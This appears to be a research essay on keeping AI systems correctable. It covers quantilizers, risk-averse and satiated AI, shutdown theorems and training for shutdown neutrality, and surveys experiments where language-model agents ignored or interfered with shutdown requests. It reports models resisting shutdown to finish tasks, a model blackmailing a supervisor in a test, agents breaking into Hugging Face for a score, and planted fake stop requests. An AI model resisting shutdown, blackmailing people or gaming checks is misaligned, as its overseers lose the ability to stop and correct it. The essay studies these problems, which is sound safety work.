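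A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a competent human trader would take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until their combined base probability reaches a fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. At q = 1 it imitates the trader, and as q shrinks it comes closer to maximizing.

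Suppose q = 0.1 and the trader is equally likely to follow any of 10,000 plans. The quantilizer keeps the 1,000 most profitable plans and picks one at random. Suppose also that the most profitable plan is a fraud that does $10 million of damage to other people, which the utility function ignores. The trader would follow that plan one time in 10,000, so the expected damage is $1,000. A maximizer always picks it and does $10 million of damage. The quantilizer picks it one time in 1,000, so the expected damage is $10,000, ten times the trader's.

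It can't be worse than that. If γ(a) is the base probability of action a, the quantilizer takes a with a probability p(a) of at most γ(a)/q. So for any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ p(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)·c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's. The inequality holds for every such cost, including those nobody thought of. As MIRI points out, it also makes a quantilizer unlikely to hand its work over to a maximizer, because doing so would be very unusual under the base distribution. This answers Armstrong well if the base distribution describes human traders, but less well if it describes today's programmers, who routinely start up AI agents.

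The guarantee covers a single choice, and MIRI acknowledged that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a disaster requires six steps in a row, and the trader would take each one time in 100, the trader would complete all six with probability 10⁻¹². If each step ranks in the top tenth, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may take each with probability 1/10 and complete them all with probability 10⁻⁶, which is a million times more likely. The quantilizer could avoid this by drawing a whole six-step plan at once, and its expected harm would again be at most ten times the trader's. But it would then choose only once from the top tenth of ordinary plans, which is a much weaker selection than choosing from the top tenth at each step.

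Developers can unintentionally cause a similar problem. If most plans are dull and developers rerun the quantilizer until it produces an interesting one, the risk depends on what fraction of the interesting plans are harmful. The base distribution may contain very few interesting plans that are harmless.

A quantilizer also fails if its base distribution is poor. The top tenth of random keystroke sequences is still almost entirely nonsense. A base distribution drawn from people's behaviour is more useful, but then the quantilizer can't reliably do things that people hardly ever manage. If one in a million of human researchers' plans would cure a disease, q has to be about one in a million for the AI to have a good chance of choosing such a plan. The expected harm could then be a million times what the researchers would cause. Quantilizers therefore offer the least protection on the very hard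 tasks that Soares had in mind.

People can't write down everything they care about, so the stated reward will leave out some failures. *When to use quantilization* makes the further assumption that the reward does account for mistakes people often make when demonstrating the task. Without some assumption like this, no method could guarantee good performance. If the unstated part of the reward can only make things worse, quantilizing gives the best guaranteed minimum. This suits an AI doing a job that people already do tolerably well.

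### Lazy AI

All these designs assume that developers can decide how an AI chooses. In practice, they train networks and then find out how they behave, so it also matters which kinds of restraint training can produce. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training can produce a very capable AI that wouldn't make the effort to take over the world.

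They ask us to imagine someone who hates doing more work than necessary. Such a person seems harmless until he gets a good chance to create a servant who will do all his work from then on. Even someone who doesn't particularly mind work might find building a harder-working mind as easy as doing the job himself. This is Armstrong's argument again, with saving effort as the motive. They also think human laziness is often just a lack of opportunity. A person with no great ambitions, offered a genie that reliably grants good wishes, might well consider wiping out malaria.

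Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training could produce a language model that talks and acts like a lazy person, for example by penalizing it for doing more than a problem required or for persisting when that would take too much effort. But they predict that the laziness would be "something like a surface patch" and would wear off as developers made the AI capable enough to cure cancer. Their main reason is that a mind that pushes the world in a certain direction has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes only a little and doesn't build anything that pushes harder.

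The servant is a problem for an AI that minimizes only its own effort. It is less of a problem for one that also dislikes causing a lot of activity by other means, though training that second preference may be harder. The claim about structure is hard to assess because Yudkowsky and Soares describe it as a recurring lesson of past research but don't cite an experiment that measures how stable the two kinds of mind are. It is also a prediction about superintelligence, so a lazy model with today's abilities wouldn't refute it.

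### Giving an AI what it wants

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research takes almost the opposite approach in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026). He suggests finding out what an AI wants and providing it where developers would give up little by doing so, instead of training the AI to want less. He compares this to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so a stable society makes sure they can get food honestly. An AI that has picked up a desire for high scores may similarly cheat to get them, but its developers would give up almost nothing by providing them.

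To find the right payment, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment S and a gamble. The gamble gives it a 99 per cent chance of whatever it wants most among the things they can easily provide, and a 1 per cent chance of something neutral. They adjust S until the AI is roughly indifferent. They then pay S for each task, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, unless they catch the AI undermining their control. Judging by its choices, the AI already has 99 per cent of what it could gain from its preferences for things developers can easily provide.

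If all its unintended preferences are of this kind, the AI should attempt a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is more than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will satisfy them. If it is 90 per cent confident that they will, it needs a chance of success above about 89 per cent. This deterrent fails if the AI is very sure that it would succeed, doesn't trust the developers, or also wants things that are harder to provide. In the last case, satisfying the easier preferences may make matters worse. Mallen imagines an AI whose motives are 90 per cent easily satisfied and 10 per cent ambitious. Once the easily satisfied motives no longer influence its choices, the ambitious ones drive nearly all of them, although the AI could still lose what the developers give it.

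Mallen also worries about laziness, because it would make an AI less useful. An AI with a guaranteed score may give up after its program has failed the tests ten times. He finds this partly reassuring. An AI that single-mindedly wanted its score would keep working for the bonus, so one that gives up is probably not pursuing anything ruthlessly enough to take over. Developers could train it to work harder, but then it might stop being content with rewards that are easy to provide. He suspects a fundamental trade-off between safety and trying hard, a view close to that of Yudkowsky and Soares.

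He differs from them mostly about timing. He doesn't expect the method to restrain a vastly superhuman AI, and recommends it chiefly for earlier systems that mean well but cut corners to score well, so that people can get honest help from them with safety research. There is little evidence so far. When Mallen tried the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, it generally denied having such preferences. In one of two trials it reluctantly took a guaranteed $50 donation to charity, and in the other it declined to choose. These results could mean that it had no such preferences, or that it thought admitting to them would look bad.

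Mallen's method should probably handle a case like the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents were after a passing mark. If they had trusted a promise of that mark for staying within their assignment, they would have lost most of their apparent motive for the attack. OpenAI could test this by running similar tasks with and without such a promise and comparing how often agents break the rules. If the rates were equal, the desire for a score probably did not drive the agents, or it was not easy to satisfy.

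An experiment on the laziness claim would have to continue after the first success. Developers could train a model to stop when a result is good enough, then train it on harder and harder problems, checking at each stage whether it still stops. They could also let it hand its work to a more persistent agent. Yudkowsky and Soares would be right about today's methods if the restraint faded as the model improved, or if the model routinely handed its work over. Mallen's approach would look much better if the restraint lasted through several generations of models and the payment S stayed small. Either result would be only weak evidence about a superintelligence.

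### Risk-averse AI

Thornley, the philosopher who criticized the coherence theorems, has proposed another way to make an AI content with little. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), he and the philosopher William MacAskill suggest training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. Unlike Simon's satisficer, these agents maximize expected utility, at least ideally. The restraint comes from the shape of the utility function:

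u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how cautious it is. The function rises steeply at first and then flattens out, never reaching 1. With α = 0.01, $40 is worth 0.33 and $100 is worth 0.63, so the AI takes $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

Suppose a misaligned AI thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe and would otherwise end up with nothing. If it valued resources in proportion to their amount, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep the peace. To the risk-averse AI, the whole universe is worth at most 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. Say people offer it x dollars and it thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that they will pay. It cooperates if

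0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which is true when x is at least $394. If it were 90 per cent sure of being paid, $82 would be enough. Spread over time, Thornley and MacAskill calculate, the $394 comes to about 10 cents a day.

An AI can also be too cautious. With α = 1, it would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394, because it values $10 almost as much as $394. With α = 0.01, it is less cautious and prefers to cooperate.

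Because the utility function is bounded, the AI's choice depends almost entirely on probabilities when the stakes are high. This makes the AI cheap to pay, but it is also the weakness Bostrom identified in bounded goals. If the AI's estimate of its chance of a successful takeover rises from 50 to 52 per cent while its confidence that it will be paid stays at 51 per cent, no sum of money will make it cooperate. Thornley and MacAskill accept that the method won't restrain an AI that is nearly certain of winning. Like Mallen, they want to use it on earlier systems, which could reveal their misalignment for a fee or help align their successors.

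They also ask whether a sophisticated AI would reason its way out of preferring a chance of $394 to a chance of the universe when the odds are so similar. An agent with this utility function satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so nobody can exploit it with a money pump, even though its preference looks foolish. It also doesn't take more risks as it gets richer. Real systems' attitudes to risk might be less stable. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) found that the threat of running out of resources can make rational agents either more cautious or more risk-seeking, so an AI that is cautious when resources are plentiful may not be cautious when its survival is at stake.

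In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, readers also worried that an AI that rebels only when it is sure to win would give people no failed attempts to learn from. The reply was that a failed attempt would have to get quite far to convince anybody, and an AI that can get that far might have a good chance of succeeding. When a reader of Forethought's newsletter asked about quantilizers, the reply was that they are similar in spirit but that nobody yet knows how to train one.

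By contrast, researchers have begun to train risk aversion. They can only use small sums, because nobody can safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world. In an early experiment, a small language model was trained on gambles with prizes of up to $100. When it then faced imaginary gambles for astronomical amounts, it chose the cautious, cooperative option about 70 per cent of the time, up from about 2 per cent before training.

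Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach models risk aversion by describing it instead of demonstrating it. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A copy of the model with the description in its prompt then served as the teacher for a copy without it. They used two Qwen and two Gemma models of 9 to 31 billion parameters, and excluded from the training the test's format, a menu of options with numerical odds.

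The researchers then changed the format of the test, for instance by placing the decision within a longer piece of work or having the model act through a software tool. On four such variations, the best character-trained version of each Qwen model made the intended choice 90 or 95 per cent of the time, while versions trained on the original test did so 46 to 57 per cent of the time. For the Gemma models, training on the original test worked at least as well as character training. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious. When the researchers removed the list of options, it turned down favourable bets on every question that checked for this.

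The training also made all four models more inclined to prefer an immediate reward to a later one. This side effect may be welcome if it makes long schemes less attractive, but it shows that training one attitude can change others. Dhoot and colleagues found only small or inconsistent changes in the models' answers about seeking power and survival.

These are answers to questions about imaginary money, and a model may answer cautiously without being cautious when it acts for itself. Better evidence would come from agents that earn real payments over weeks and have tempting but harmless opportunities to take more than their share. The theory predicts that an agent that refuses a 50 per cent chance of a huge illicit gain should accept once the chance of success exceeds its confidence that it will be paid. If trained agents still refused at 70 or 80 per cent, something other than risk aversion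 would be restraining them, and it might also restrain an AI that expected to win.

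## What makes a system resist shutdown and correction

Low thresholds, caution and payment all make resistance less attractive to an AI that still has something to gain from it. Developers could also investigate where that gain comes from and whether they can remove it.

### Where the gain comes from

Suppose an AI is translating a large legal archive, and people may switch it off before it finishes. The archive has a chance x of getting translated if the AI keeps running and a chance y if it shuts down. An action that lowers the probability of shutdown from g to f raises the chance of a finished translation by

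(g − f) × (x − y).

If g = 0.9, f = 0.2, x = 0.95 and y = 0.05, the gain is 0.63. If a second translator is ready to take over, y might rise to 0.94, which would cut the gain to 0.007. The gain is zero once the archive is complete, and negative if the AI has started to ruin the files.

A system that would gain from avoiding shutdown will resist only if it can affect the shutdown, its behaviour depends on how the shutdown would change the result, and nothing else it cares about outweighs the gain. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which can't resist for the same reason an ordinary chess program can't. None of the three conditions requires the system to pick the option with the highest score.

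The formula also applies to other kinds of correction. If developers retrain the translator to write summaries, the machine keeps running but the archive stays untranslated, so an AI that steers toward a translated archive has as much reason to avoid retraining as to avoid shutdown. When Soares and colleagues set out the problem in 2015, they therefore asked for an AI that lets people alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures, and stays correctable as it changes.

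### Thornley's theorems

Thornley proved three theorems about when agents will tamper with a shutdown button. In the first, an agent can leave the button alone (with, say, a 50 per cent chance of a press), try to prevent people from pressing it (10 per cent), or try to get it pressed (90 per cent). Its choice affects only this probability. The theorem states that the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press.

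Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists six conditions behind this result. In plain words, they are:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- If it prefers one result to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.
- It doesn't care if probability moves between results that it likes equally.
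- It predicts its own later choices and takes them into account.
- It cares about what follows from tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself.

The result depends mostly on the third condition. An agent that prefers to stay on will choose a 90 per cent chance of staying on over a 50 per cent chance. The strength of the preference doesn't matter, because in this setting the agent gives up nothing by tampering.

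These conditions require much less than expected-utility maximization. They include neither completeness nor continuity, and the fourth is related to independence but much weaker. An agent with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album could satisfy all six and still prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, as long as it firmly preferred continuing to operate over being shut down.

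Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have a preference between stopping and carrying on. If an agent's preferences are complete and it prefers neither, it must like the two exactly equally, so the smallest improvement to either will make it prefer that one. A useful agent has to notice small differences in how well its work is going, so it will rarely be indifferent.

According to the third theorem, a patient agent will give up something now to control the shutdown button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. It might lose an hour of work today to protect a thousand hours next year. Developers can't simply train this patience away, because long projects require it.

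Thornley also assumes that an agent never takes an action when it prefers another available one. Satisficers and quantilizers violate this assumption, which is why a satisficer's threshold could determine whether it resisted inspection.

Thorstad accepts the proof of the first theorem but doubts that the sixth condition holds once somebody has asked the agent to stop. His dog, for example, likes to eat disgusting things but will drop them when told to. A request could likewise change an AI's behaviour, both because it is evidence that carrying on may lead to disaster and because an AI that respects people's wishes will treat defying a request differently from carrying on when nobody has objected.

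Both effects depend on what the AI cares about. A translator that learns its operators expect a disaster will stop if it wants to avoid the disaster, but learning this gives it no reason to stop if it cares only about the archive. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an aversion to tampering with the button. Thorstad replies that developers need to train this aversion only if the AI is already willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore people who beg it to stop, and he asks for an argument that it would be. His reply shifts the dispute from the theorem to the AI's goals. People might also want to switch off an AI that is merely doing its job badly, and their request would then not be a sign of disaster.

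### Caring about more than the result

An AI that cares how it achieves its results would violate the sixth condition. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) distinguishes preferences over future states from all other preferences. He accepts that an agent with preferences over future states, such as "the bridge is standing in 2030", should act like a utility maximizer, because otherwise it will satisfy those preferences less well. But a preference such as "people could switch the AI off whenever they wanted" is about everything that happens along the way.

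An AI might prefer to finish its task and also prefer not to stop people from switching it off. Suppose it values a finished bridge at 1 and subtracts w if it ever stops people from switching it off. If disabling the switch would raise the chance of finishing the bridge from 60 to 95 per cent, the AI leaves the switch alone as long as w is more than 0.35. It still plans, gets around ordinary obstacles and picks the plan with the highest expected score.

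In the discussion of his post, Byrnes said he had a mixture like this in mind. He thought an AI that was only partly concerned with long-term results could be only modestly less powerful than one concerned with nothing else. He thought it could still modify itself, find creative ways to reach its goals and endorse its own preferences on reflection.

One commenter thought the distinction had some merit but didn't work, because the second category is extremely broad. It includes the preferences of the twitching robot, but also those of an AI that wants to be in charge at every moment. Another commenter pointed out that preferences over whole histories are still about the physical world, and that Turner had found they could lead to more power-seeking than preferences over states. So developers have to train an AI to have this particular preference, since not just any preference that isn't about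 the future is enough.

The preference must also be strong and well defined. If the AI later takes on a project that it values at 100, a penalty of 0.35 will not protect the switch. An AI might also talk its operators out of ever using the switch, even though they technically still could. Some participants also worried that an AI with mixed preferences would come to care only about results as it reflected on itself.

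### Not caring how long it runs

Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness, which *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) identifies as an assumption shared by several theorems about shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he suggests training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. A delivery robot with POST would rather deliver ten parcels by evening than eight by evening, but it has no preference between ten by evening and four by noon. It would still have no preference if either option included one more parcel.

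In the real world, an agent can usually change only the probability of running for longer. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies what he calls Neutrality+. The agent maximizes expected utility but ignores how likely each length is. It prefers option X to option Y if

Σ u(X given length l) > Σ u(Y given length l),

where the sums run over all the possible lengths, and both options leave every one of these lengths possible.

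Say the robot will shut down at noon or in the evening, with equal probability. If it leaves the button alone, it delivers 4 parcels by noon or 10 by evening. Blocking the button takes time and costs one parcel in either case, but makes it 99 per cent likely that the robot runs until evening. An ordinary maximizer compares

½ × 4 + ½ × 10 = 7 with 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 9 = 8.94,

and blocks the button. The neutral robot compares 4 + 10 = 14 with 3 + 9 = 12 and leaves it alone.

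The same arithmetic shows two gaps in the rule. If blocking the button doesn't reduce the number of parcels the robot delivers, both sums are 14 and the rule doesn't favour either option. If disabling the button also makes the robot faster, so that it delivers 5 parcels by noon or 12 by evening, it will disable the button to gain speed.

To train such agents, researchers run an agent through the same small maze many times without letting it remember earlier attempts. The maze contains coins and a button that delays shutdown. A coin of value c earns

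λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where i is the number of the attempt, k is the number of available lengths, a is how often the agent has already chosen its present length, m is the most it could have collected in that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent on its third attempt gets 0.9 times the basic reward if it chose the same length both times before, and about 1.11 times if it chose the other length both times. It can't alternate on purpose, because it doesn't remember what it did. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

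Thornley and colleagues (2025) first tried this with simple agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 mazes and tested them on 200 new ones. They measured usefulness as the share of available coins an agent collected given the length it had chosen. They measured neutrality as how random that choice was, on a scale from 0 to 1 when there are two lengths. An agent that picks one length 79 per cent of the time scores about 0.75. Their agents scored about 0.75 or 0.77 for neutrality, depending on the training algorithm, while conventionally trained agents scored 0. Their agents were also more useful in the new mazes, scoring 0.74 against 0.67 and 0.64 for the conventionally trained ones. The researchers suspect that acting randomly kept the agents from memorizing the training mazes.

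For a later version of the study, Cullen and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them in an unfamiliar setting where they could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. According to *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Qwen's average probability of choosing to influence shutdown was 0.62 before training and 0.30 afterwards, while Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which this was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1 per cent or less.

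This is an improvement, but Neutrality+ implies that an agent should never give anything up for something it doesn't value. If an agent has an independent 30 per cent chance of interfering at each opportunity, the chance that it interferes at least once in ten opportunities is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. The results also come from small models in simple settings.

The main objection is that neutrality can make an agent less useful. Thorstad argues that a longer run is often better because the agent can do more good in it. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one offers a hundred. A conventional agent extends the game and gets a hundred. A perfectly neutral agent is equally likely to choose either length, so it averages 50.5. It still gets the maximum usefulness score because the measure compares it only with agents that chose the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge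 that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. They reply that in an uncertain world, neutral agents should act like people who are sure they can't affect when they will die, and such people can still work well. They have not yet tested this, and it could fail in some cases. For instance, if a flat battery counts as a shutdown, a robot may have no reason to recharge.

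POST also doesn't deal with retraining. Retraining may not change how long an AI runs, and POST allows an AI to have preferences between trajectories of the same length. An AI that satisfies POST could therefore be willing to shut down but still try to keep its goals.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

A third approach changes what an agent learns from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and takes it indoors, so it gets no reward for the trip. Trips outside therefore average only 0.5, and the robot learns to stay in, although its owner wants the boxes fetched. A more capable robot might learn to disable the off switch.

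To avoid this, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, not as an event in its surroundings. Whether the agent then learns to avoid interruptions depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and a similar method called Sarsa both adjust the estimated value of an action towards

reward + γ × (value of the next action),

where γ discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent does next. Sarsa uses the value of the action it actually takes, including one that a person forces on it. Interruptions therefore lower Sarsa's estimates but not Q-learning's.

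The proof that Sarsa fails uses a world with two states and a discount factor of γ = ½. In the first state, the agent can take action B, which gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps it there, or action A, which gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second state. In the second state, A earns 1 again, but people may interrupt and force the agent to take B, which earns nothing there. Without interruptions, always taking A is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and always taking B is worth 1.8. If people interrupt at least half the time, going to the second state is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still learns to take A. A small change fixes Sarsa. After an interruption, the modified version updates its estimate with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one it was forced to take.

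A trained Q-learning agent is a maximizer in the sense that it picks the action with the highest estimated reward, yet it doesn't learn to avoid interruptions. Thornley's first theorem applies to agents that fall short of maximizing and still block the shutdown button. Maximizing is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for resistance, which depends on whether the agent's choices take account of how shutdown affects the things it cares about.

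The result for Q-learning assumes a finite world where the agent can reach any state from any other and keeps trying every action. Interruptions must also leave it enough chances to explore. Orseau and Armstrong proved a similar result for an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic world a computer could simulate. They left open whether all policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, could easily be made safe in this way. Reinforcement learning for language models often uses such methods, as Cullen and colleagues did.

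A more serious limitation is that these guarantees cover what an agent learns from interruptions, not what it can work out in advance. An AI that has read about off switches can predict the effect of a shutdown without experiencing one. And an agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again has no reason to keep its off switch and might discard it to save weight. It also won't prepare for a shutdown at two o'clock every morning, a problem that Orseau and Armstrong say may require a completely different solution.

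### The Palisade experiments

In July 2025 the AI safety group Palisade Research published *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, which reported that some language models interfered with a shutdown to finish a task. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) extended the work to more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models.

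The models had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad's account, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

Explicit instructions greatly reduced resistance in some models. When the user's message told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of trials when told that shutdown came first even if it interfered with the task. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over literally everything else. Models were consistently less likely to obey an instruction in the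 system prompt, the standing instructions that developers write, than one in the user's message. This surprised the researchers, and it matters because developers would naturally put a safety rule in the system prompt.

Thorstad thinks these results provide little evidence about catastrophes, because they come from one task in which nothing important was at stake, and he attributes most of the problem to a single model. The first point is fair, but the second holds only when the researchers told the models to comply. Without that instruction, three models resisted about nine times out of ten. An operator who has to switch off an AI in an emergency may not have given it that instruction beforehand.

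### Were the instructions unclear?

Researchers at Google DeepMind examined the same set-up in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025). They read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models that had resisted, and concluded that it was misguidedly trying to complete what it saw as its main goal. The resistance disappeared when they stated clearly that complying with shutdown took priority.

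Thorstad describes two further variations in which researchers tested three leading models. In one, they told the models how to let the shutdown happen. In the other, they explained that the shutdown would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. None of the models resisted in either variation, though the second message should have been especially likely to provoke resistance from a system that wanted above all to survive.

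A Palisade researcher replied that both groups thought the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, not from a general wish to survive, and that Palisade had not claimed otherwise. But he wasn't satisfied with the evidence, because showing that a behaviour exists doesn't explain how training produced it.

Others disputed the word "ambiguity". One commenter imagined a pupil taking a maths quiz who is told to give up his pen if anyone tries to take it. The pupil would hardly think he should hide the pen. In the discussion of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, another commenter suggested that the models realize avoiding shutdown helps with many goals but don't consider this reason enough to override an explicit order. If so, a clearer order changes the outcome without removing the models' reason to resist.

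Someone replied by distinguishing two forms of instrumental convergence. In the narrow form, a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. In the general form, training has made the model preserve itself whatever it is doing. The experiments fit the narrow form and provide little evidence of the general one. A commenter on *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* doubted that there is a sharp line between the two, and expected short-sighted resistance to turn gradually into the broader kind. That could happen as tasks get longer, since a system with a ten-year task might have much more use for a backup copy than one with a ten-minute task.

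### Interrupting real work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested newer models by cutting off recordings of AI agents at work at various points and inserting a request to stop. They used 50 tasks or sessions each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, which are sets of programming and command-line tasks, and SWE-chat, which contains real conversations between developers and coding agents. With seven models, six versions of the request and ten positions, this made 63,000 tests.

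An agent that gets a stop request can't be sure who sent it, so Biyani and colleagues gave the agents a tool for checking the sender's signature. With the tool available, agents failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without signatures, and another in which they planted a fake stop request inside a file or a database result, where the agent should carry on working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

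| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

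In a simple test, Fable 5 could be mistaken for resistant because it ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests when it had no signature check. But it also ignored all but one of the planted requests, and it always complied on Terminal-Bench when it could check the sender. Gemini looks obedient in the second column largely because it will stop for almost anyone, which an attacker could exploit.

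The signature check did not remove all the non-compliance. In SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the failures came after the agent had verified that the request was genuine. Kimi, for instance, verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked for a postponement because it hadn't submitted its finished work. Some of the failures are less serious than they sound. In 18.5 per cent of the SWE-chat failures classified by reason, the agent agreed to stop and didn't ask for more time, but used the command for postponing.

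Biyani and colleagues list two important limits of their tests. First, they test whether an agent stops when asked, not whether it would prevent people from asking, so an agent that talked its operator out of sending the request would get a perfect score. Second, the agents' only known goals were the tasks they had been given, and an agent that had acquired its own goals in training might resist more.

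### What explains the resistance

The simplest explanation is a trained habit. Developers reward agents for finishing tasks and seldom for abandoning them halfway, so an agent may just produce its next command. In 77 per cent of the failures without signatures in *ShutdownMod*, the agent carried on working without formally refusing to stop. On SWE-bench, the agent gave no reason in over half of the failures with signatures. Continuing to work doesn't by itself count as outcome-steering, since an agent can ignore a message without working around any obstacle.

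Habit would explain non-compliance less well if agents took account of whether anyone still wanted the result. Of the six requests, the one saying that the task had been cancelled and nobody would use the work produced the lowest rate of non-compliance in all three collections. On SWE-chat, the rate was 0.3 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for a plain order to stop. Neither message mentioned ending the AI itself, so the difference suggests that at least some agents were pursuing a useful result. On SWE-bench, non-compliance also generally became more common later in the recording, rising from 0.3 to 1.2 per cent, and agents more often claimed to be nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked in the middle, partly because fewer agents were suspicious of the request later on.

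An agent trying to finish a task is steering toward an outcome if it gets past various kinds of obstacles to do so. The models Palisade tested come closer to this than agents that merely keep working, because they actively interfered with the shutdown. But overcoming a single kind of obstacle is weak evidence of outcome-steering. The agents that broke into Hugging Face overcame several kinds to get a passing mark.

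Unclear instructions explain part of the behaviour, since clearer ones reduced it so much. An agent that misjudges which of two instructions takes priority can still steer competently towards the wrong target, as a loyal employee might, but people can correct it by telling it what they want. Doubts about the sender explain another part, and accounted for 39 per cent of the failures on Terminal-Bench. Neither explanation covers an agent that confirms a genuine and explicit request and still carries on.

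Role-play is harder to rule out. Models have learned from many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and a test that resembles one may prompt them to continue the story. In an Anthropic experiment that Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It then blackmailed the supervisor over the affair. The neat plot could have prompted this dramatic ending. A model playing a part may steer within the story, and could do real harm if it had real tools, but its behaviour would depend on cues that ordinary work lacks.

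Biyani and colleagues' results are some evidence that role-play isn't the whole explanation. The researchers asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to be a test. The average was 0.79 for SWE-chat transcripts, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use, while the benchmark tests scored 0.95 or more. Yet agents ignored requests more often on SWE-chat than on SWE-bench. But the agents may not have shared the judges' opinions, and SWE-chat and SWE-bench also differ in their tasks and in how the researchers delivered the requests.

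A system that resisted shutdown out of self-preservation would be steering towards its own continued operation, but this explanation has the least support of those considered here. On SWE-chat, agents resisted a manager's order to "terminate immediately" less than a plain request to stop working. On Terminal-Bench, however, a scheduled shutdown of "this instance" produced the highest rate of resistance, 6.4 per cent. Agents that ignored scheduled shutdowns usually said they were putting the task first, though that may not have been their real reason.

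A better test would announce the shutdown after the model has handed in its work, when a desire to finish no longer gives it a reason to resist. Researchers could also promise that another copy will complete the task, which makes y nearly equal to x in the formula for the translator. Resistance that came from pursuing the task should then mostly disappear, while resistance that came from self-preservation should persist. Biyani and colleagues suggest letting agents influence whether a shutdown request gets sent, to catch those that act before anyone asks them to stop. They also propose testing models deliberately trained to have bad goals.
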